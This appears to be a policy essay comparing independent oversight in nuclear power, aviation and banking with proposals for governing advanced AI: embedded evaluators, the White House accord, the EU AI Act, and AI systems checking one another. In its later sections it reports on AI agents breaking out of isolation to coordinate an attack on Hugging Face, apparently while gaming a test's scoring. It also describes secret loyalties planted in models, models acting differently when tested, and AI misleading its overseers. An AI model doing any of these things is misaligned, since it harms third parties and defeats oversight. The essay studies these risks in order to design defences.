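Some of this looks simpler in hindsight than it was. Seismologists disagreed about how likely such a wave was, and regulators everywhere receive warnings of disasters that never happen. The regulator also doesn't fully explain the accident, because the Onagawa plant had the same regulator and was nearer to the earthquake's centre, yet shut down safely. Its owner had built it on higher ground. An independent NISA could have required TEPCO to be as cautious as Onagawa's owner had chosen to be. Japan closed NISA in 2012 and created a regulator outside the economy ministry.

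### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. It could not employ enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The aircraft included software that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it rising too steeply. There were two of these sensors, but the software used only one at a time. A faulty sensor could therefore make the software push the nose down repeatedly, and Boeing relied on the pilots to recognise the problem and stop it.

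A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed less than five months later, killing 157. After an 18-month inquiry, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay he considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the result but didn't tell the agency. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the committee's five main factors.

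After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that there might be about 15 more fatal MAX crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on a repair.

Aviation authorities in other countries had the power to keep the aircraft out of their airspace, but they had largely accepted the American certificate under agreements that spare them from repeating the work. Dozens of approvals therefore rested on one examination, and a mistake in it was a common-cause failure for all of them.

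They stopped relying on the FAA within days of the second crash, on Sunday 10 March 2019.

| Date | Who grounded the 737 MAX |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union, among others |
| 13 March | Canada and, a few hours later, the United States |

On 11 March the FAA had told the other authorities that the aircraft was airworthy. It changed its mind after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two crashes were alike. Most of the others had acted before they had that evidence. They knew only that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off, and decided this was enough to stop flights while investigators found out more. Some may have had other motives; China, for example, was in a trade dispute with the United States. No one could overrule them, and a mistaken grounding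 would have cost money without endangering lives.

The independent authorities were thus good at grounding the aircraft but had done little to check it beforehand. The two crashes were public knowledge, but finding the fault in 2017 would have required Boeing's test results and engineers with time to study them. The authorities were more thorough when the FAA cleared a repaired version in November 2020. The European agency did not finish its own review until January 2021, and it added conditions.

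A committee that advised the American transport secretary in January 2020 found delegation effective and doubted that more direct FAA involvement would have made the aircraft safer. The committee may be right about most parts of most aircraft, which have an excellent record. But in this case, the people with the crucial information worked for the company that would have to pay for the delay.

### Investigators and confidential reports

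Aviation also has bodies that try to learn from failures but don't regulate. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and has been separate from the transport department since 1975. The separation matters because FAA investigators examining a crash might have to report that their own agency had approved a dangerous design. The board can report such a mistake, but it can't ground an aircraft or order a repair. It publishes recommendations, which the FAA has to answer. In September 2019 it criticised the assumptions about how quickly pilots would react to the MAX's software. The board's lack of enforcement power may even protect its independence, because the Supreme Court left room for independent agencies that exercise no executive power.

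Accident investigations usually begin after people have died, so airlines also need reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but no national scheme passed the warning to TWA's pilots.

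The FAA set up a scheme for reporting safety problems in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year it asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing them, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation. A laboratory technician who pricks her finger has the same reason to prefer reporting it to a body that can't punish her.

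The MAX shows the limits of such schemes, which help only if somebody with the power to act reads the reports in time. The evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and that crew switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down. Their written report left out some of the most important symptoms, and the aircraft flew again in the morning. In November 2018 American pilots complained to NASA's scheme that their manuals barely explained the new software. Those complaints were in a public database when the second aircraft crashed.

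### Countrywide changes its supervisor

Before 2008, an American bank could choose its main federal supervisor by choosing its type of charter, whereas an airline couldn't choose which authority controlled American airspace. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised national banks, the Federal Reserve supervised their parent companies, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks, known as thrifts, and the companies that owned them. The OTS got its income from fees on the firms it supervised, so it lost income whenever one left.

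The OCC and the Federal Reserve supervised Countrywide Financial, a giant mortgage lender in California. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* reported that the company planned to move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter, under a system some considered more tolerant. According to National Mortgage News, Countrywide said it wanted to grow under a single primary regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision announced its approval on 5 March 2007 in *OTS Approves Countrywide Application*, and the change took effect a week later. Countrywide's chairman, Angelo Mozilo, said the change brought supervision into line with the company's "strategic objectives".

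A later press report, *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008), says that executives switched because they felt under pressure from their existing supervisors and that the OTS promised more flexibility. HousingWire, citing a Financial Week article, describes lower requirements for reserves. In August 2007 Countrywide could no longer borrow in its usual markets and had to draw on an emergency credit line of $11.5 billion. In January 2008 Bank of America agreed to buy the company.

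The switch can't have caused that collapse, because only five months had passed and Countrywide had made most of its worst loans earlier, under the two supposedly stricter supervisors. The case does show that a firm could leave a supervisor that had begun to press it. That possibility weakens every supervisor, including those whose firms stay, because each knows it may lose a client by being strict.

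Washington Mutual is better evidence about the OTS itself. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a Senate subcommittee's report, counts more than 500 serious deficiencies that OTS examiners found at the bank and its subprime lender, Long Beach, between 2004 and 2008. But the examiners' superiors mostly accepted the bank's promises to improve. The bank's fees made up at least an eighth of the agency's revenue. A second regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), had a strong reason to be careful because it would have to pay depositors if the bank failed. When the FDIC asked to examine the bank's loans more closely, the OTS resisted. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

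In a 2010 law, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and gave its work on thrifts to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), according to the OCC's history pages. The same law generally stopped banks from changing supervisors while under a serious enforcement order. This restriction addresses the problem more directly, because it keeps several regulators but prevents a troubled bank from escaping the one that is correcting it. Merging all the regulators would not guarantee that banks stay sound. Britain had a single bank regulator, and Northern Rock still needed emergency support in September 2007.

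### When a second body helps

One explanation fits much of this record. A second body reduces risk if it has its own information, funding that the first body can't withhold, and the power to act, but having several bodies increases risk if firms can choose which one regulates them.

| Body | Own information | Independent money | Power to stop the activity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC's safety panel, 1956 | Yes | No | No | The AEC overruled it |
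| Foreign aviation authorities, 2017 | Little | Yes | Yes | They accepted the American certificate |
| The same authorities, March 2019 | News of two crashes | Yes | Yes | They grounded the aircraft |
| FDIC at Washington Mutual | The OTS limited it | Yes | In part | It pressed too late |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Yes | Yes | No | It influences rules by publishing |
| NASA's reporting scheme | Yes | No, the FAA pays | No | Pilots use it |

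The safety board and NASA's scheme don't fit the rule. Both are useful without any power to stop a flight, and NASA's scheme depends on the regulator's money. They gather information and pass it to people who can act. Power and secure funding matter most for a body that has to stop someone against their will.

The groundings don't quite fit either, because authorities with almost no technical information of their own made the right decision. Grounding an aircraft takes less knowledge than approving one. That agrees with the earlier calculations, which favoured letting many people stop dangerous work but only a few start it.

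NISA's failure suggests that the list should also include a motive to act. The agency had the warnings and considerable authority over TEPCO, but no reason to use either, because its parent ministry wanted the plants to run. The OTS had even more information about Washington Mutual and also failed to act. Madison's requirement that officials have a personal motive to resist addresses both failures better than another power or a larger budget would.

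The rule about choice holds up better, although it rests mainly on one industry. The FDIC and the OTS overlapped at Washington Mutual, and more overlap would probably have helped, because the bank couldn't drop the FDIC as a supervisor. Countrywide switched from two supervisors to one. The danger came much more from the firm's freedom to choose its regulator than from the number of regulators. When a firm can choose, it needs approval from only one of them. Gargano (2026), in *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump*, points out that the ruling on dismissals also covers the FDIC, so one president may be able to direct bodies that used to disagree.

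Four cases can make this explanation plausible but can't establish it. Three conditions, each present or absent, give eight combinations, and these cases don't cover them all. Every case also comes from an inquiry into something that went wrong, and none is a regulator that combined both tasks and did well. Sagan's qualified praise for the American military's control of nuclear weapons suggests that a study of such a regulator might be less gloomy. Inquiries can also exaggerate the importance of ignored warnings. If a regulator receives 100 warnings, acts on 90 and suffers one disaster from the remaining ten, investigators will find the warning it ignored and may never look at the 90 it acted on.

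The changes at the NRC allow a comparison of the same reactors before and after a loss of independence, but a decade without an accident would be only weak evidence that they were still as safe, as it is at Pirbright. If each of about 95 American reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage in a year, the chance of at least one such accident in ten years is about 9 per cent. If the risk doubled, that chance would be about 17 per cent. Earlier evidence will have to come from smaller things, such as how often the NRC refuses an application that the White House favours, and whether its inspectors keep finding faults that the plants' own staff have missed.

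## How the choice arises for advanced AI

In the United States, a company can release a powerful AI system without government permission, whereas an aviation authority must certify a new type of aircraft before any airline can carry passengers in it. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes an order of June 2026 that lets the government review the most capable AI systems before release, but only if their developers agree. A few companies therefore largely decide for themselves what to build, how to test it and when to stop.

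People disagree about who should build the most advanced AI and who should permit it. The builder could be one national or international project, or several competing developers. Permission could come from one licensing body or from several regulators with overlapping duties. Any answer to one question can be combined with any answer to the other. For example, five competing companies could all need a licence from the same agency, or a single government project could answer to a legislature, a court and foreign inspectors.

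Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every intellectual task, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. An AI model resembles a dangerous virus in that anyone who has a copy can make more, and nobody can recall them all. A model can also do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, so a regulator that examines only finished products may act too late.

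### Lessons from older treaties

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. It defines centralisation as the degree to which a set of AI issues falls under one global institution.

One large body has more authority than many small ones. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental treaties have no central body, and they have sometimes contradicted one another. From 1987 the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of chemicals that strongly warm the climate, and governments took nearly thirty years to correct this. Taking part in a single body also costs less, since poor countries and charities can't send people to dozens of meetings. Separate bodies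 also have to compete for the few experts in machine learning.

But a central body takes a long time to create. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The tariff talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent.

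Cihon and colleagues also fear that a central body would be brittle. Lobbyists would need to capture only one institution, and it might keep its original mission after the technology had changed. If it failed publicly, governments might lose faith in better proposals too. They add that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its institutions fail at once. However, one bad safety test that all the institutions rely on could cause that.

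Strict rules also discourage countries from joining a treaty. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. This trade-off is especially difficult for AI, because a treaty would be nearly useless without the countries most reluctant to accept limits.

Forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever body suits one's interests, can help or harm. Rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property to the WTO despite protests from developing countries. Yet campaigners against landmines won a ban by leaving a forum that had stalled.

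Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central body matters more than whether governance is centralised, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because governments would find it hard to replace. They expected fragmentation to continue and proposed monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, work together and fill the gaps.

The gaps in AI governance have changed since 2020, when Canada and France had just failed to win the G7's support for an international panel on AI. By late 2026 the European Union and several American states had AI laws, but no international body could order a developer to stop. AI agents had also broken into a company's computer systems without being told to. The dispute has narrowed from everything people call AI to the few companies that train the most capable models, which makes a central body with a limited mandate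 more practical than it looked in 2020. But the slow pace of treaties looks worse now that developers can release several generations of a model before governments finish negotiating.

### One project or several

The most ambitious proposal for central control is an international agreement to delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely. Its supporters acknowledge that the agreement would give up some beneficial uses of AI, surrender the American lead, hurt industry and investors, and expose sensitive information to inspectors. They also concede that it would create some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present race creates more.

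Such an agreement would depend on monitoring chips. The supply of computing power is highly concentrated, so inspectors could monitor large collections of advanced chips far more easily than the sheets of glass in Bostrom's example. But any limit on computing power would have to keep falling, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less. The agreement would also face the Baruch Plan's problem of persuading the leading country to stop first and accept a ruling against itself.

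*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes a single project and recommends ways to make it safe. Under its recommendations, the project's board would approve red lines on how much authority AI systems may have in research, and oversight would increase as AI speeds up the research. The paper also suggests building controls into the chips. The red lines would bind the staff, but the board could change them unless someone outside the project could dismiss board members.

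Merging AI companies into a single project might leave more time for safety work, but the project might not use the time that way. Suppose that a training run takes nine months on one company's chips, and that three companies could finish it in three months by pooling theirs. The merged project could spend the other six months on tests, but if it feared a foreign rival, it might start the next run instead.

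Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, argued in 2024 that merging Western AGI projects would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. They were unsure whether merging would slow the race, since China might speed up in response to a large American project.

Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden developed that worry in a 2025 report on coups that rely on AI. A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse his orders, with AI systems loyal to him. An insider could also build a secret loyalty into a system, which might pass it on to later systems it helps design. Or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan, hack or develop weapons. The report's remedies include auditing systems for hidden loyalties and giving several parties access to the most powerful capabilities.

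A single project makes exclusive access much more likely, because nobody else would have a comparable system to help them notice or resist a coup. Having several projects protects against this only while they are about equally capable. It also gives an insider more places to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, since carelessness at any one project could let it through.

A single project might not keep humanity in control of AI, though its defenders could say it would. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that one group can have it while another loses it. A project's leaders could be fully in control of their AI while everyone else had lost the ability to decide anything important. People can also lose control without AI gaining any, for instance if AI disrupts the food supply, and stopping one rogue system would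 not restore the control they had lost.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they call nonproliferation by analogy with nuclear weapons. They argued in 2025 that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power and would leave society dependent on too few systems. They prefer resilience, such as better protected computer networks and stronger institutions, which overlaps with Buterin's defensive technologies. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and their case is weaker if there is less time than that to build defences. AI systems have since attacked a real company during a test, though the attack also shows why companies need better defences whoever builds AI.

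In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a more formal distribution of power. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, and want each of the four to check the others through a federal, polycentric arrangement. They don't claim that AI is conscious or a legal person, but a company's AI usually serves the company, so counting it as a separate actor could let the company shift blame onto it. They also say that their scheme presupposes a liberal democracy, so it doesn't address how to restrain a project in a country without independent courts.

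The top authority might itself be an AI. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements and finds that it fails four. Better design might fix two of these failures by limiting the authority's remit and keeping it working under stress. He sees no remedy for the other two, because people could neither follow the reasons for its decisions nor effectively contest them. Its superior knowledge would make it a good adviser but would not give it the right to rule.

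### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that someone had attacked its systems. Four days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, which had lasted from 11 to 13 July. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using software tools. OpenAI had been testing how well these agents could hack.

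METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on the incident in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

The public therefore heard of the attack from Hugging Face, the victim, before OpenAI had traced it to its own test. This supports the case for resilience, because Hugging Face didn't need access to OpenAI's laboratory to see that something was wrong. The incident is less reassuring about attacks that do irreversible harm within three days.

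A licence for finished models would not have prevented the attack. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it happened much earlier in development than the stage at which outside evaluators have usually tested models. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Much also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn from the model alone.

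OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two people from METR and one from another nonprofit were at first given two days at the company, and eventually six in total. They had so much material to read that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident.

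No outside body could have ordered OpenAI to admit these investigators. An official accident investigator, such as the National Transportation Safety Board in aviation, can investigate without being invited.

In November California sued OpenAI. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 incidents that he says showed a "loss of control" and blames a culture that puts growth and speed before safety. No court has tested these claims. If he is right, competition contributed to the failure, which would support the case for a single project. But the suit shows an advantage of keeping the builder separate from the state. A government that ran the only project would have to take action against itself, and might instead conceal the failure, as the Soviet government did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

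### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to control the pace of development. As a first step, he promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. On 12 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same at his company, with "employee-like access" for the evaluators.

Anthropic reported in October that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says the six team members have company hardware, offices and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can remove narrowly defined passages before publication. METR may then publicly question the removal without revealing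 the missing text.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. At the lowest of the company's three levels of access, an evaluator investigates a narrow subject and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, started at this level.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

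These terms are narrower than what Altman promised. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and chooses which employees the assessors may interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so this would be an unwise way to report a danger in confidence.

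OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to extend the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for choosing capable assessors without being forced to, but concludes that it hasn't kept Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair. Apollo also has the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers can discount its findings accordingly.

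The companies still choose their evaluators, which brings back the problem of an authority that picks its own auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. But independence also depends on who pays. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a reason not to alarm them. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. A fee on every developer, distributed to evaluators by a public body, could stop any one company from cutting off its critics' funding.

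METR now works inside both companies. If its methods have a blind spot, its reports on both will miss the same problems. But an evaluator who has seen two companies can compare them and tell if one is unusually careless, which an evaluator of a single world project could not do.

None of these evaluators can stop a training run or delay a release. They resemble the aviation safety board, which can only publish and recommend. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

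### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the four layers of oversight that each company promises: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

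This is formally a moderate hierarchy, with some separation between the people who build and the people who check, but every layer belongs to the company except the auditor, whom the company hires. The accord is voluntary, with only a statement that it may make sense "over time" to turn its promises into law. If a board ignored its auditor, nobody could use the accord to overrule the board. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the standards "morally binding".

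The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards, so the companies will write the rules their auditors judge them by. These meetings carry a legal risk, because an agreement among competitors to hold back a dangerous product can look much like price-fixing. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. This is a practical argument for a public authority with a legal mandate, which could order all of the companies to slow down without that risk.

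Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, on 4 October. It is under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and senior officials from the defence and personnel departments. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do. It will also look at how people report AI incidents.

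The Force coordinates policy and has no announced power to stop a developer. Its stated task is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". If it became a regulator, it would have the same conflict as the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear technology and judged its safety. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in June, the president can also dismiss the head of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that might otherwise have acted without his approval.

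### Laws that bind

Other authorities don't need a developer's consent. Illinois has passed a law requiring safety audits, and California created a process in October for validating AI auditors. Validation partly addresses the need to oversee auditors, because an incompetent or compromised one can lose the right to do the work. Neither law makes the auditor responsible for the developer's decisions after reading the report.

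The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model directly or through independent experts, and restrict or recall it from the European market. The developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, which makes this the clearest existing case of a central body that can overrule AI companies and be overruled itself. But the Commission's power covers only the EU market, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite critics who say the Act concentrates on the moment a product enters that market. A company could still run a dangerous test on another continent with a model it never sells in Europe.

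American developers prefer one national framework to many state laws. OpenAI published a plan for one in June 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the plan's "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and independent evaluation.

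One federal regulator could hire specialists whom Illinois can't afford, and developers would fill in one set of forms. Whether it would be safer depends largely on whether states can still set stricter rules. If federal law sets a minimum and lets states demand more, state regulators can still make up for a weak federal one. If federal law replaces state laws, one captured agency could leave every American developer without effective oversight. The earlier record of banks is another reason to keep several regulators, provided that companies can't choose among them. If a state law covers every model on sale in the state, a developer can't easily escape it by moving its head office.

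| Arrangement | Who can overrule the developer | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, but evaluators can publish what the company allows | Readers, if they can see what the company withheld |
| White House accord | The company's own board | The same board |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody, unless it gains new powers | The president |
| State audit laws | State authorities, as far as each law allows | Courts, and Congress if it replaces the laws |
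| EU AI Act | The European Commission, within the EU market | The EU's courts |
| A single national project | The government that runs it | Courts and legislators, if they can see inside |
| An international treaty | Its members, if they can agree | The same members, who may also withdraw |

### AI systems that check AI systems

The investigators at OpenAI used AI agents because three people couldn't read everything that 1,200 agents had written. Investigators will face this problem more often as AI does more of the work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, although the ratings came from Anthropic's own models.

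An essay with the same title as Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies her control loop to this change. A smaller research team has fewer potential whistleblowers and less internal criticism, so it may contain more single points of failure. Embedded evaluators would also have fewer employees to interview. The essay adds that AI, unlike most hazards, can act on the people and institutions that oversee it, for instance by tampering with records, misleading officials or influencing a law.

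One answer is to have AI models check one another, which works best if they make different mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg tested whether more than 350 language models do. They compared the models' answers to two public collections of test questions and had some models judge job applicants from their CVs. In one collection, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33 per cent of the time.

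Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. The more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying a second model from a competitor may therefore add less protection than it appears to.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will be marked wrong together for giving the right one. The tests also used exam questions and CVs rather than attempts to catch a misbehaving agent, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But the result agrees with the 2026 experiment on AI-written programs.

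Disagreement between two models can signal an error, as it can between the Swedish railway's two signalling programs. On the figures above, comparing the models' answers would expose 40 per cent of the cases in which both are wrong, rather than the 67 per cent expected if their wrong answers were random. The models may also be wrong on the same questions more often than chance would suggest. If each is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, with independent errors and random wrong answers, they would agree on a wrong answer in about 1.3 per cent of cases. If, at the same error rate, both are wrong in 12 per cent of cases and agree in 60 per cent of those, they would agree on a wrong answer in 7.2 per cent of cases, more than five times as many.

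A model that grades another's work can also be biased. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved. If a developer used its newest model to supervise a copy of the same model, the supervision would be particularly lenient.

Agents that can communicate are even less independent. About 700 of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test joined the same attack, so they shouldn't be counted as 1,200 separate chances that one would refuse to take part. A company that uses one agent to check another has to make sure that the two can't coordinate, and it needs evidence of this from somewhere other than the agents.

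AI checkers are still worth having because they can read far more than people can, and some of their errors differ. Users can test for shared errors by planting faults for the checkers to find, as an agency could test its reviewers with invented proposals. Users can also compare the checkers' conclusions with records that no AI system involved can change, as Meselson's team did with the airport's weather records. If an AI company's agents had attacked an outside firm, that firm's network logs might serve as such records.
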